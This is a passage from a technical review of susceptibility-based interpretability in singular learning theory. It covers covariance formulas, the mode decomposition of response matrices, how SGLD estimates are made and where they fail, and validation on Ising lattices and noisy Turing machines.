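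Near an ordinary minimum, then, the covariance has a simple reading. $\langle\psi\rangle$ falls like $1/t$, so its derivative is $-\langle\psi\rangle/t$, and to leading order

$$\chi_{xy} \approx -\frac{1}{t}\,\langle\psi\rangle.$$

Here $\langle\psi\rangle$ is how much more the disturbance of the weights raises the loss on this token than on the average token. Tokens with fragile predictions get negative susceptibilities, and tokens with sturdy predictions get positive ones.

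In the previous section's example, a term missing from the susceptibility cancelled it exactly. That term is $t\langle\psi\rangle$, and the susceptibility contributes $t^2\chi_{xy} \approx -t\langle\psi\rangle$ to the rate of change of the LLC. The two must cancel to leading order near every minimum of this kind, because the LLC there is $d/2$ whatever the data. A response matrix can therefore be full of large entries even when the LLC does not change.

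### Whether structured responses reveal a cubic term

Elliott and Murfet go further and argue from the formula that the curvature part averages to zero over the data and so carries no information about which data points couple to which directions. They conclude that all the structure must come from the cubic part, and they take the structured responses that Baker and colleagues measured as direct evidence that $T$ is not zero.

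The argument does not work. The cubic part also averages to zero, because the average of $\nabla\ell_{xy}$ over the data is $\nabla L$, which is zero at the minimum. Any per-token susceptibility averages to zero over the training distribution by construction. The structure in a response matrix consists of differences between tokens, and a quantity that averages to zero can still differ from token to token.

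Linear regression is a counterexample. With loss $(y - w\cdot x)^2/2$, the population loss is exactly quadratic in the weights, so $T=0$. The curvature part for a data point with inputs $x$ is $x^\top\Sigma x - d$. Statisticians call $x^\top\Sigma x$ divided by the sample size the point's leverage, and use it to measure how unusual the point's inputs are. Leverage varies between points and follows any clustering in the inputs.

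Suppose there are two weights, both zero in truth, and two equally common kinds of input, $(\sqrt2, 0)$ and $(0, \sqrt2)$. Treat each weight as a component. Including the baseline term from the previous section, the component susceptibilities multiplied by $t^2$ are:

| | component $w_1$ | component $w_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| input $(\sqrt2, 0)$ | −¾ | +¾ |
| input $(0, \sqrt2)$ | +¾ | −¾ |

These are two perfectly clean modules, one for each kind of input, in a model with no cubic term.

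The split between the two parts depends on the choice of coordinates, a further difficulty that Elliott and Murfet partly acknowledge. Near a minimum with an invertible Hessian, a suitable change of coordinates makes the loss exactly quadratic and removes $T$. The susceptibility keeps its value if the prior changes along with the weights, so the contribution that looked cubic now comes from the token's curvature and the prior. One could still ask how large each part is in a network's original weights, but answering that would require estimating them separately, because structured responses alone do not show it.

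### When the Hessian is singular

Neural networks have directions of zero curvature, where $1/\lambda_i$ is infinite and the expansions above do not hold. The covariance remains well defined as long as the posterior is a proper distribution, but it depends on $t$ in a different way.

In a model with one weight $w$ and loss $L = w^4$, the second derivative of $L$ at zero is zero. Suppose two equally common tokens have losses $w^4 + w^2$ and $w^4 - w^2$, which average to $L$. For the first token, $\psi = w^2$. Since $\langle w^2\rangle$ is about $0.34\,t^{-1/2}$, the identity $\mathrm{Cov}[K,\psi] = -d\langle\psi\rangle/dt$ gives a covariance of about $0.17\,t^{-3/2}$. Because the loss is flatter than near an ordinary minimum, doubling $t$ divides the response by 2.8 instead of 4.

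One could therefore learn something about the landscape by measuring the same response at several temperatures. *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models* (2026) perturbs the temperature itself and derives a hierarchy of responses. Its experiments on mixture models, reduced-rank regression and neural networks show qualitatively consistent behaviour. It proposes these responses as diagnostics for finite samples, to complement quantities, such as the learning coefficient, that the theory defines only in the limit of infinite data.

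In the general case, Elliott and Murfet first separate the directions in which the Hessian is invertible from the rest. The invertible directions contribute a Gaussian factor, to which the earlier formulas apply. The remaining directions contain the singular geometry. Analysing them requires resolution of singularities, a technique from algebraic geometry that finds coordinates in which the loss is locally a product of powers of the coordinates.

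Their practical advice is to use an observable that is zero at every minimum of the loss when the aim is to learn how the loss rises around those minima. The minima of a singular model often form a curve or surface, such as the curve $ab = 6$ in the toy network from the background section. The observable $\phi = a$ varies along that curve although the network's output does not. As $t$ grows, the posterior concentrates on the curve, but the variance of $a$ does not shrink to zero. It mostly measures how far the prior lets the samples spread along the curve. The excess loss is zero at every minimum by definition, and the component observable is zero at the minima on the slice where only the component's weights vary.

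The loss on a single token, measured relative to its value at $w^*$, is zero throughout the set of minima only under the extra assumption that all the minima make the same predictions. This assumption holds if some weight setting reproduces the true distribution exactly. No one expects a language model to do that on real text, so one minimum may have lower loss than another on some tokens and higher loss on others. Some of a token's covariance may then come from the weights moving along the set of minima.

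The Gaussian penalty of the local posterior matters more in practice, because it limits how far the samples can wander in flat directions. For a quadratic loss, the samples have variance $1/(t\lambda_i+\gamma)$ in direction $i$, and that direction contributes

$$\frac{\lambda_i\,(\partial_i^2\ell_{xy} - \lambda_i)}{2\,(t\lambda_i+\gamma)^2}$$

to the covariance. For a given difference in curvature between the token and the average, the contribution is largest at $\lambda_i = \gamma/t$ and falls towards zero in flatter directions. *Towards Spectroscopy* used $\gamma = 300$ and $n\beta = 3$ for Pythia-14M, which puts the peak at a curvature of 100. If the sampler draws from the intended distribution, the flattest directions contribute very little at these settings, contrary to the slogan that they dominate.

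The same formula helps to explain the control experiment with pure Gaussian noise, where $t=0$. The contribution is then proportional to $\lambda_i(\partial_i^2\ell_{xy}-\lambda_i)$, so steep directions contribute most. In that experiment the leading pattern explained 87 per cent of the variance, compared with 71 per cent when the loss was included, and opening and closing quotation marks no longer fell into separate groups. The loss therefore still affected the results when it was included, despite the strong penalty.

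Finally, training stops near a minimum, not exactly at one. The penalty therefore keeps the samples near a point where the loss has a nonzero gradient, so a term like an influence function reappears.

### Modes: patterns in the data

The landscape analysis treats each token separately, so explaining why many tokens should get similar responses requires a definition of what they have in common. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (Chen and Murfet, 2025) provides one. For a fixed context length, the true probabilities $q(y|x)$ form a table with a column for every context and a row for every possible next token. A singular value decomposition that accounts for how often each context occurs writes this table as a sum of modes. Each mode is the product of a strength $s_\alpha$, a pattern $v_\alpha(x)$ over contexts and a pattern $u_\alpha(y)$ over continuations.

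*Towards Spectroscopy* works through a small example with three contexts, each ending in a full stop and each occurring a third of the time. The next token always begins with a capital letter after the first context and is always a newline after the second. After the third, either can follow, here with equal probability.

| Context | Capitalised word | Newline | Loading on mode 1 | Loading on mode 2 |
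|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph continues | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.22 |
| Paragraph ends | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1.22 |
| Ambiguous | ½ | ½ | 1 | 0 |

Mode 1, with strength 0.71, captures what the contexts share, which is that a capital or a newline is expected after a full stop. Mode 2, with strength 0.58, captures the contrast between the contexts. The probability of a capital is 0.5 times the loading on mode 1 plus 0.41 times the loading on mode 2. For a newline, the second term changes sign. The ambiguous context has no loading on mode 2, even if its two continuations have unequal probabilities.

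For real text, nobody knows the full table, which would have $50{,}304^k$ columns for contexts of $k$ tokens with the Pythia vocabulary. Chen and Murfet estimated some modes from the Pile, and *Towards Spectroscopy* describes the results as patterns involving punctuation, infinitives and newlines. Chen and Murfet point out that the modes also depend on how the tokeniser splits the text.

### Splitting the response matrix

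At each weight setting $w$, the losses $\ell_{xy}(w)$ also form a table over contexts $x$ and continuations $y$. One can expand this table in the products $v_\alpha(x)\,u_\beta(y)$, pairing every context pattern $v_\alpha$ with every continuation pattern $u_\beta$ and including enough extra patterns to make the list complete. The coefficients $\Phi_{\alpha\beta}(w)$ measure how much the losses vary along each pair of patterns.

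*Towards Spectroscopy* substitutes this expansion into the covariance. The result is its decomposition theorem:

$$\chi^C_{xy} = \sum_{\alpha,\beta} s_{\alpha\beta}(xy)\,\chi^C_{\alpha\beta} - \bar\chi^C, \qquad \chi^C_{\alpha\beta} = -\mathrm{Cov}[\phi_C,\Phi_{\alpha\beta}].$$

The token's propensity for the pair, $s_{\alpha\beta}(xy) = v_\alpha(x)\,u_\beta(y)$, depends only on the data. The response of component $C$ to the pair is $\chi^C_{\alpha\beta}$. The constant $\bar\chi^C = \sum_\alpha s_\alpha\chi^C_{\alpha\alpha}$ makes the susceptibilities average to zero.

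The response matrix is a product $SR$ with the same row subtracted from every row, where $S$ couples tokens to modes and $R$ couples modes to components. For a broad probe such as computer code, the probe's row of $S$ is the average of its tokens' propensities.

For a fixed context length, the theorem is exact and assumes nothing about the network. Its proof uses only the linearity of the covariance and the completeness of the patterns, so it would also work for any other complete orthonormal set of tables, even one chosen arbitrarily. The theorem is therefore not evidence that networks organise themselves by modes.

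*Towards Spectroscopy* also claims that tokens cluster because they follow their contexts for similar reasons. This assumes that the context matches only a few context patterns, the continuation matches only a few continuation patterns, and the matched pairs ($\alpha=\beta$) outweigh the mixed ones. These conditions hold perfectly if each context has exactly one continuation, no two contexts share a continuation, and the contexts have different frequencies. Each mode is then a single context with its continuation.

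They fail in the full-stop example. A capitalised word after the first context has propensities of 0.71 and 0.87 for the matched pairs (1,1) and (2,2), and the same values for the mixed pairs (1,2) and (2,1). Mixed pairs have large propensities whenever the context and the continuation both load on two modes, because a propensity is the product of one number from each.

A second problem is that, with the complete list of patterns, contexts that look similar to a reader do not have similar propensity vectors. The vectors of any two different pairs of context and token are perpendicular, and each has length $1/\sqrt{q(x)}$, so a context with a probability of one in a million gives a vector of length 1,000. The complete list includes patterns that distinguish contexts without affecting what comes next, and these count as much as any others.

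*Towards Spectroscopy* handles this by considering only the leading modes, on which related tokens may agree. But the susceptibilities are then close only if the network barely responds to the other modes, which depends on the network rather than the data. Chen and Murfet offer some support for this condition by proving that LLC estimates are insensitive to modes below a certain strength, assuming that the network's gradients are insensitive to them too. The estimates then describe the data distribution without its weakest modes, and the inverse temperature sets how much detail remains.

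That result does not necessarily hold for single tokens. Each mode's contribution to the population loss has the mode's strength $s_\alpha$ as a factor, so weak modes contribute little. A per-token probe has no such factor, and its propensities for weak modes can be very large on a rare context.

### Which part describes the network

$S$ contains no information about the network. $R$ contains all of it, but $R$ is not free of the data: the posterior, the observable and the patterns that define $\Phi_{\alpha\beta}$ all come from the training distribution. Nor can one recover the two factors from the response matrix alone. Rotating the columns of $S$ and the rows of $R$ together leaves the product unchanged, so one would have to know the modes from elsewhere. (Elliott and Murfet also apply the word "modes" to the singular vectors of the response matrix itself. Those mix both factors and need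 not match any mode of the data.)

Clusters of tokens in the response matrix, such as the hundreds found in Pythia-14M, can come largely from the data, with the network contributing only a cut-off on weak modes. Suppose that the tokens already form groups on the leading modes, and that $R$ has random entries for those modes and zeros for the rest. A random linear map from many dimensions to a few dozen tends to keep well-separated groups apart, so the response matrix would still have clusters that people could interpret, even though each of the 32 components would measure only a random combination of the leading modes. The Gaussian control fits this explanation to some extent, since it still produced more than half as many clusters.

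Differences between components are better evidence about the network, because every column of the response matrix uses the same $S$. Two components with the same column in $R$ would respond identically to every token, however rich the data. So when one set of heads responds to repeated sequences and another to punctuation, the difference must come from $R$.

Comparing networks on the same tokens also isolates $R$. $S$ stays fixed, so any change in the raw response matrix, apart from sampling error, reflects a change in $R$. *Embryology of a Language Model* compares stages of training this way, averaging susceptibilities over categories of token such as brackets or repeated sequences. According to *Towards Spectroscopy*, such an average approximates the response to a single mode, up to a scale factor and the constant $\bar\chi$, if the category's tokens share a large propensity for that mode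 and have small average propensities for the others. The averages start small and grow during training, as expected if the network learns its responses to these patterns. Standardising each stage separately would hide that growth, because it gives every column the same spread.

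## Estimating susceptibilities by sampling, and how far the estimates can be trusted

No one can average exactly over millions of weights, so in practice susceptibilities are estimated from a few hundred sampled weight settings. The quality of the estimates depends on whether the samples come from the intended distribution, how far they are from the trained network, and how many there are.

### The procedure

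SGLD resembles ordinary training with noise added to every step. To sample the weights $v$ of one component, the program keeps all other weights at their trained values $u^*$ and repeats

$$v_{i+1} = v_i - \frac{\epsilon}{2}\Big[n\beta\,\nabla_v L_m(u^*,v_i) + \gamma\,(v_i - v^*)\Big] + \eta_i,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the step size, $L_m$ is the loss on a small random batch of $m$ contexts, and $\eta_i$ is Gaussian noise with variance $\epsilon$ in each coordinate. The gradient pushes the weights towards lower loss, the penalty pulls them back towards $v^*$, and the noise keeps them moving. With small steps and a long run, the visited settings approximate the local posterior restricted to the component.

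For one network the whole calculation runs as follows.

1. Run a chain of such steps for each component, starting from the trained weights.
2. At every draw, record the training loss and the loss on each token or probe of interest.
3. For the baseline term, run one further chain in which all the weights move, and record the same losses.
4. Combine the records into one number for each component and token.

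For draw $i$ of the component's chain, let $K_i = L_n(w_i) - L_n(w^*)$ be the excess loss and $D_i = \ell_{xy}(w_i) - L_n(w_i)$ the token's loss relative to the average. Let $D'_j$ be the same difference at draw $j$ of the unrestricted chain. The estimator is

$$\hat\chi_{xy} = -\frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r} K_i D_i + \Big(\frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r} K_i\Big)\Big(\frac{1}{r'}\sum_{j=1}^{r'} D'_j\Big).$$

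Baker and colleagues use $\epsilon = 0.001$, $\gamma = 300$ and $n\beta = 30$, and average over four chains. Each chain has 200 draws with batches of 64 contexts for whole probes, and 100 draws with batches of 16 for single tokens.

### What it costs

For one checkpoint, meaning the weights saved at one point in training, Baker and colleagues expect the cost to scale as

$$mC(T + kF),$$

with $m$ components, $C$ draws (around 100), $k$ probe datasets, and costs of $T$ for a training step and $F$ for a forward pass. The factor $m$ is there because every component needs its own chain. For observables that are losses on other examples, one unrestricted chain would serve for all of them.

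Estimating whole-probe susceptibilities for the 3-million-parameter transformer at 29 checkpoints used ten A100 GPUs for about 20 hours each, or roughly 7 GPU-hours per checkpoint. The per-token runs covered only the final checkpoint of four networks and used 16 A100s for 50 hours each, or 200 GPU-hours per network. They took this long because every draw requires the loss on about 164,000 tokens from each dataset.

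The group also ran the method on all 384 attention heads in each of two public language models, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, for around \$2,000 and \$5,000 per checkpoint, or about \$5 and \$13 a head. They see no obstacle to reaching 10 billion parameters, and they think preliminary work suggests that a subset of the heads may be enough. As models grow, they worry more about whether simple data analysis can find the structure of a more complicated model.

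### From the population loss to a finite dataset

Elliott and Murfet identify three approximations made in computing a susceptibility from its definition. The first replaces the population posterior with the empirical posterior. In the earlier one-weight example, with data of variance 1, the population posterior is centred on the true mean and the empirical posterior on the sample mean, which is typically $1/\sqrt n$ away. Both have width $1/\sqrt{n\beta}$, so the offset is about $\sqrt\beta$ widths. At $\beta = 1$ the offset is about one width, and at small $\beta$ it hardly matters.

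The general result uses the loss kernel, which is the covariance between the losses on two data points $z$ and $z'$ as the weights vary over the posterior:

$$\kappa(z,z') = \mathrm{Cov}\big[\ell_z(w) - \ell_z(w^*),\ \ell_{z'}(w) - \ell_{z'}(w^*)\big].$$

The kernel $\kappa(z,z')$ is large when the same disturbances of the weights raise the loss on both $z$ and $z'$. For the excess loss of the whole network, the susceptibility to $z$ is the average of $\kappa$ over all pairs minus the average of $\kappa(z,z')$ over $z'$. In the one-weight example with $n\beta = 30$, the kernel is $zz'/30 + 1/1800$. Both averages equal $1/1800$, so every susceptibility is zero, and averaging loses the kernel's information about which data points the weight links.

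According to the consistency theorem, the difference between the empirical and population susceptibilities tends to zero in probability as $n\beta\to\infty$ and $\beta\to0$, and the expected difference also tends to zero. Elliott and Murfet leave the proof to a companion paper, which shows that the empirical kernel converges to the population kernel for each pair of points and adds a bound that controls the averaging over the data. A generalised kernel extends the result to other observables, including those restricted to a component.

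This gives limited assurance, because the theorem, as the primer states it, concerns the absolute error. The susceptibility of the excess loss tends to zero as $n\beta$ grows, so an estimator that always returned zero would also satisfy the theorem. After standardisation the relative error matters, and controlling it would require knowing how fast the absolute error shrinks. The experiments are also far from the limit of large $n\beta$. Because $L_n$ is an average per token, $n\beta = 30$ gives the data the weight that Bayes' theorem would give to 30 tokens, in a network with 3 million parameters.

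A simpler argument fits the practical case better. If $n\beta$ stays at 30 as the dataset grows, $L_n$ approaches $L$ and the two posteriors become the same, but the susceptibility does not shrink to zero. With a large corpus, using a finite dataset is probably the least troublesome of the three approximations.

### The factor that standardisation removes

The second approximation comes from freezing the rest of the network. The average of the component observable under the full posterior is

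$$\langle\phi_C\rangle = \frac{Z_C}{Z_{\text{full}}}\,\langle K\rangle_C,$$

where $Z_C$ is the integral of the unnormalised posterior over the component's weights alone, with the others at $u^*$, and $Z_{\text{full}}$ is its integral over all the weights. The ratio is the factor left out of the component susceptibility earlier, and it equals the posterior density at the trained values of the frozen weights. It can be astronomically large. If the posterior consisted only of the Gaussian penalty, the ratio would be $\sqrt{\gamma/2\pi} \approx 6.9$ for each frozen weight, which for 3 million weights gives a number with about 2.5 million digits.

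Elliott and Murfet call the susceptibility without the factor "renormalised", meaning only that they have rescaled it; the term is unrelated to the renormalisation group of physics. Standardisation cancels the factor, but it also amplifies sampling error. If a component barely responds to any token, its column is mostly sampling error, and standardisation scales that error up to the same spread as the signal of a strongly responding component. Principal component analysis, the usual next step, then gives the two columns equal weight.

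### What the distance penalty leaves visible

The third approximation replaces exact averages with SGLD draws. Perfect draws from the local posterior would have variance $1/(n\beta\lambda + \gamma)$ in a direction of curvature $\lambda$, so at Baker and colleagues' settings the penalty outweighs the loss wherever $\lambda$ is below 10.

| Curvature $\lambda$ | Variance without penalty | Variance with penalty | Contribution to the LLC with penalty |
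|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1/3 | 1/303 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 1/30 | 1/330 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 1/300 | 1/600 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 1/3000 | 1/3300 | 0.45 |

Each of these directions would contribute ½ to the LLC without the penalty, but with it the estimate is a soft count of the directions whose curvature exceeds about 10. The penalty also reduces the differences among flat directions. The Laplace formula gave a direction of curvature 0.1 a hundred times the weight of one of curvature 10, and with the penalty it gets only about twice the weight.

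The estimates are worse for directions that are flat to second order. If the loss rises as $w^4$, singular learning theory assigns the direction a contribution of ¼. At these settings, the samples spread only about 0.058 to either side, where $w^4$ is around $10^{-5}$, and the estimated contribution is 0.001. The fractional exponents that distinguish singular models from regular ones therefore have almost no effect on the estimate unless the quartic coefficient is in the thousands. Supporting the claim that susceptibilities draw their information from a network's flat directions requires different settings, or direct evidence that the result does not depend on $\gamma$.

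The measurements are still meaningful, because the Gaussian penalty is a legitimate prior and the covariance identity holds exactly for the posterior that includes it. But the experiments measure the response at one scale of disturbance, which the experimenters chose.

Lowering the threshold $\gamma/n\beta$ would let the estimate count more directions, but it is not clear where to stop. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) computed the curvature spectrum of all 144 attention heads and MLP blocks in Pythia-1B, using the Fisher information matrix, which gives the curvature of the change in the model's predictions. The spectrum has no gap. Over the range that matters, lowering the threshold tenfold roughly quadruples the count of constrained directions, with no sign of a plateau, so an LLC estimate does not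 settle at a natural value.

### Step size and sampling error

For a quadratic loss, we can calculate how SGLD behaves. In a flat direction at Baker and colleagues' settings, the penalty removes 15 per cent of the displacement at each step, so the starting point's influence mostly fades within about ten steps. The finite step size inflates the variance there by only 8 per cent. The error is much larger in steep directions. At a curvature of 100, the samples have almost six times the correct variance, and above about 123 the chain diverges. A step size of 0.001 is therefore safe only if the component has no very steep directions. SGLD does not correct these errors by accepting or rejecting each proposed move, as some samplers do.

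Successive draws are also correlated. If the program keeps every step as a draw, the 400 draws of a per-token run are equivalent to 100 to 250 independent draws for estimating a correlation. A token whose true correlation with the excess loss is zero will then typically have an estimated correlation of 0.06 to 0.1 in absolute value. This error has little effect on averages over thousands of tokens, but single values need caution.

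The errors are also correlated between tokens, because the estimates for all tokens use the same weight draws. If two tokens follow the same pattern and their losses rise and fall together, a chance correlation between those losses and the excess loss will give both tokens nearly the same false response. Tokens of the same kind can therefore have similar estimates, and even form a cluster, when the component does not respond to them at all. An error in the unrestricted chain similarly shifts the estimates for every component in the same direction, because they all use that chain for the baseline.

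The close agreement between whole-probe and averaged per-token susceptibilities limits how large the random error can be. This agreement cannot reveal a bias caused by $\gamma$, $n\beta$ or $\epsilon$, because both sets of runs used the same values. Baker and colleagues call sampling quality the main limitation of their method. A stricter test would repeat the analysis with fresh chains and different settings, then compare the resulting groups of components. Repetition on independently trained networks, covered below with the two-layer model measurements, addresses chance errors but also keeps the settings fixed.

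### Draws that leave the trained network behind

Networks sampled from a local posterior should behave much like the trained network. Ji and colleagues checked this in Pythia-1B on predicting closing brackets in nested strings. They defined a region in which the predictions barely change, with an average divergence from the original predictions of at most 0.02 nats and further limits on loss, accuracy and the movement of the weights. They ran SGLD with the settings of a reference implementation, $\gamma = 100$ and $n\beta = 636$ or 1,700, on five components and the full model at four checkpoints. None of the chains ended inside the region. At the smaller step size, the typical displacement was three times the root-mean-square size of the weights.

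The LLC estimates were negative in at least 21 of the 24 conditions at each setting, with a median of −172 at the smaller step size and $n\beta = 636$, even though a learning coefficient cannot be negative. This happened because the gradient term, although small compared with the noise, fine-tuned the model on the bracket strings and brought the loss below its starting value.

This last failure may not carry over to susceptibilities, because Pythia-1B was not at a minimum of the bracket loss, whereas Baker and colleagues sample with the loss on the network's own training data. The Pythia-1B chains were also short for their settings. They ran for 160 steps, but with $\gamma = 100$ and a step size of $10^{-5}$, the penalty takes about 2,000 steps to pull a weight back, compared with about seven steps for Baker and colleagues' penalty.

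The displacement is harder to dismiss. At $\gamma = 300$, a weight in a flat direction has a standard deviation of 0.058 no matter how long the chain runs. Ji and colleagues calculate that a spread of 0.063 is 2.6 times the typical size of a weight in Pythia-1B. In another of their runs, on the full model, a spread of only about 0.03 raised the bracket loss from 1.38 to 10.56, close to the 10.83 that guessing uniformly among the 50,304 tokens would give.

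Small networks tend to have larger individual weights, so the 3-million-parameter transformer may tolerate $\gamma = 300$ well. The estimator already records the excess loss at every draw, so anyone can check whether the sampled networks still work. We cannot assume that the same value will work for larger models, especially for the unrestricted chain that supplies the baseline.

Tightening the penalty enough to hold the weights of Pythia-1B within 5 per cent of their typical size would require a $\gamma$ of about 700,000. At $n\beta = 636$, the penalty would outweigh the loss at every curvature below 1,100, and the samples would reflect little except the penalty. Raising $n\beta$ as well restores the influence of the loss but makes sampling harder. Ji and colleagues tried this with a slower sampler that includes the accept-or-reject step. Of 630 matched pairs of runs, 405 passed the convergence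 checks. The failures were concentrated at $n\beta$ of 100,000 and above and at the widest spread for MLP blocks.

When draws move far enough from the trained weights to ruin the model, an LLC estimate can end up mostly tracking the ordinary loss. The estimate is proportional to the sampled loss minus the trained loss, so if every chain ends at about the same high loss, only the trained loss varies. Across the 154 checkpoints of Pythia-1B, the full-model estimate had a correlation of 0.99 with the negative of the trained loss, though the relation was much weaker after the first 2,000 training steps. A susceptibility is less affected because constants don't change its covariance term, but its baseline term contains the average excess loss and so has the same problem.

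Far-reaching draws still carry some information. For individual components, the same SGLD estimates partly followed the development of a feature the model uses for the task, the distance to the last unmatched opening bracket (partial correlation 0.46). None of the local measures followed it. Changes between neighbouring checkpoints showed no such relation.

The ranking of components is more stable than the size of the estimates. In Ji and colleagues' sweep, averaging over only the last 60 draws instead of the whole run nearly doubled the typical SGLD estimate but left the ranking almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.994. With the more careful sampler, doubling or halving the spread or $n\beta$ kept the rank correlation at 0.975 or higher on a panel of 18 components. This is encouraging for LLCs but weaker support for structural inference, which looks for modules in the small part of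 the variation that remains after removing the shared pattern. That part may be unstable even if the overall ranking is stable.

The choice of coordinates mattered much more. A Gaussian penalty measures distance in the units in which the weights are written, and those units are partly arbitrary. For example, doubling one matrix in an attention head and halving the next leaves the head's output unchanged. Ji and colleagues compared a penalty in units of each matrix's typical weight with one in the raw units, which also had a different overall scale. On the synthetic brackets, the rank correlation between the LLC estimates and the effects of ablation was 0.64 with typical-weight units and 0.86 with raw units. On brackets in natural text, it was 0.16 and 0.56, respectively. Both sets of chains had converged, so the gap reflects the choice of posterior, and more draws would not close it.

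## Tests on systems whose structure is known beforehand

Nobody has a list of a trained language model's true modules to check a response matrix against, and the person who judges whether a group of heads makes sense is often the one who named it. With a lattice that has a wall through it, or a program with an explicit table of rules, the correct structure is known beforehand. If the responses don't reveal the wall, either the method or its settings are at fault, and the failure can't be explained away by reinterpreting the groups.

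### Walls in a lattice of spins

Elliott and Murfet ran two experiments on the Ising model, the grid of up-or-down spins from the background section. Neighbouring spins align more strongly as the inverse temperature $\beta$ increases. The critical temperature corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 0.44.

For the first experiment, they removed the middle column of a 20×20 grid, except for one site that serves as a gap, and chose a probe spin in the left half. At each of several temperatures, they drew 20,000 configurations and computed the covariance of the probe with the total magnetisation of each half. These covariances give the response of each half to a weak field on the probe, by the covariance identity.

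At high temperature ($\beta$ below about 0.2), both covariances were small. Between 0.3 and 0.4 the left half responded much more than the right, and the ratio of their covariances peaked above 25 near $\beta = 0.35$. Near the critical point both covariances were large, and the ratio dropped towards 1. Whether the wall can be seen therefore depends on the temperature. For a neural network, $n\beta$ and the distance penalty $\gamma$ set the corresponding scale, and no theory gives the value at which a module should show up. A module that is missing from the response matrix at one setting may appear at another.

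Beyond the critical point, both covariances collapsed only because the simulation got stuck with most spins pointing the same way. In the true equilibrium distribution, the covariances would stay large. Elliott and Murfet compare the stuck simulation to the local posterior, which also covers only one region of the possible weights.

The measured peak in the ratio probably marks the point where 20,000 samples become too few to measure the right half's response accurately. The left half contains the probe, so its covariance tends to 1 as $\beta$ falls to zero, while the right half's covariance tends to 0. The exact ratio therefore grows without limit at high temperature. Even if all the samples are independent, the sampling error of the right half's covariance at $\beta = 0.35$ is about 0.3, and a ratio of 25 implies a covariance of only about 0.5.

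The wall also accounts for only part of the ratio, because spins far apart are weakly correlated on any lattice. The known correlation length at $\beta = 0.35$ is about 2.6 sites, which gives an estimated ratio of about 8 for a probe in the middle of the left half with no wall. The grid wraps around, so its left and right edges touch along all 20 rows, and correlations can pass between the halves there. This connection is much wider than the gap in the wall, but Elliott and Murfet attribute the loss of contrast near the critical point to correlations passing through the gap. A run on the same grid without the wall would have separated these effects.

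The second experiment comes closer to such a comparison. Elliott and Murfet removed the sites along all four edges, so that the grid no longer wraps around, and built one horizontal wall across the right half. Region A is the open left half, B is above the wall, and C is below it. Each region contains two probes. The covariances at $\beta = 0.44$ were approximately as follows.

| Probe | Region A | Region B | Region C |
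|---|---|---|---|
| $A_1$ (upper part of A) | 25–41 | 15 | 3 |
| $A_2$ (lower part of A) | 25–41 | 4 | 13 |
| Both probes in B | 11–16 | 25–41 | 0–1 |
| Both probes in C | 11–16 | 0–1 | 25–41 |

Elliott and Murfet give these ranges for the whole group of entries. B and C barely respond to each other, although they are adjacent and both respond to A, which indicates the wall between them. Every probe responds most strongly to its own region, but this alone does not reveal a wall, since it is also true of A and B, which have none between them. The two probes in A also differ in a way that reflects their positions. The wall stays visible at a temperature where the column in the first grid no longer made a difference, so a temperature that suits one structure may not suit another.

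### Programs with a known table of rules

In *Interpretability for Turing Machines*, Snikkers, Salazar and colleagues (2026) applied the method to small programs, which, unlike spins, perform a task. The known structure here is how the program reaches its answer.

A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape and is always in one of a few states. For each combination of symbol and state, a rule gives the symbol to write, the next state and the direction to move. Because the rules are discrete, they cannot change slightly as a network's weights can. *Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2025) solves this problem with noisy Turing machines, in which every entry of a rule becomes a probability distribution. One machine in that paper detects the letter A. When it reads an A in its "reject" state, it should switch to "accept", and a noisy version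 does so with a probability slightly below one. Each possible error, such as writing a B or moving left when it should stay, is a separate direction in which the machine can vary.

Snikkers and colleagues sample noisy machines near an exact solution. The loss measures how often the machine ends in the wrong state after a fixed number of steps. The data shift gives more weight to one input string, and a component is one entry in the rule table. Each input has up to three symbols, all drawn either from the letters A and B or from the digits 0 and 1, which gives 28 inputs. The machine should accept those that contain an A or a 0. It has a start state, two intermediate states $s_1$ and $s_2$, and final states for accepting and rejecting. It cannot write and always moves right, so only the choice of next state varies. The rule table has one entry for each pair of a symbol and a non-final state,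 so the five symbols (including the blank) and three non-final states give 15 components.

The main theorem concerns rules that a given input never triggers. Write $\ell_x$ for the loss on input $x$ and $L$ for the average loss, both of which are zero at the exact solution. If the machine never consults rule $C$ while processing $x$, then disturbing that rule alone leaves $\ell_x$ at zero. The term $\langle\phi_C\,\ell_x\rangle$ therefore drops out of the covariance, which leaves

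$$\chi^C_x = \langle\phi_C\rangle\,\langle\ell_x\rangle + \Big[\langle\phi_C L\rangle - \langle\phi_C\rangle\langle L\rangle\Big].$$

The bracket does not depend on the input. In a block of the response matrix where no input triggers any of the rules, every column is a multiple of the same list of numbers $\langle\ell_x\rangle$, plus a constant, so the block has rank at most two.

Components with no effect on an input do not simply get zeros. The varying part of their values comes from the baseline described earlier, which averages over disturbances of the whole machine. If all the averages were restricted to the component, each column would be constant and the rank would be at most one.

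Elliott and Murfet announced this result for a machine whose controller passes letters to one subroutine and digits to another. An input of digits never enters the letter subroutine, so the block that pairs digit inputs with that subroutine's rules has rank at most two. The same is true of the block that pairs letter inputs with the digit subroutine's rules. The low rank is informative only if the rules are grouped by state. Grouping them by the symbol they read would give low-rank blocks in every read-only machine, because an input of digits can't trigger a rule for the letter A however the program is organised.

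The published theorem applies the same argument to another kind of separation. A machine is path-separable if its non-start states can be divided into two groups, one visited only on accepted inputs and the other only on rejected inputs. The blocks that pair accepted inputs with the rejecting group, and rejected inputs with the accepting group, have rank at most two. The machine with a controller and two subroutines is not path-separable because each subroutine handles both accepted and rejected inputs. Its accept/reject blocks have rank 3 or 6, depending on how one groups the states.

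Snikkers and colleagues tested this on every solution to the task. There are about 30.5 billion possible rule tables, of which 18,980,499 classify all 28 inputs correctly. Many of these differ only in rules that no input triggers, so they set the unused rules to a standard value, which left 38,019 machines. They then estimated a response matrix for each machine. The rank bound held for some grouping of a machine's states if and only if the machine was path-separable.

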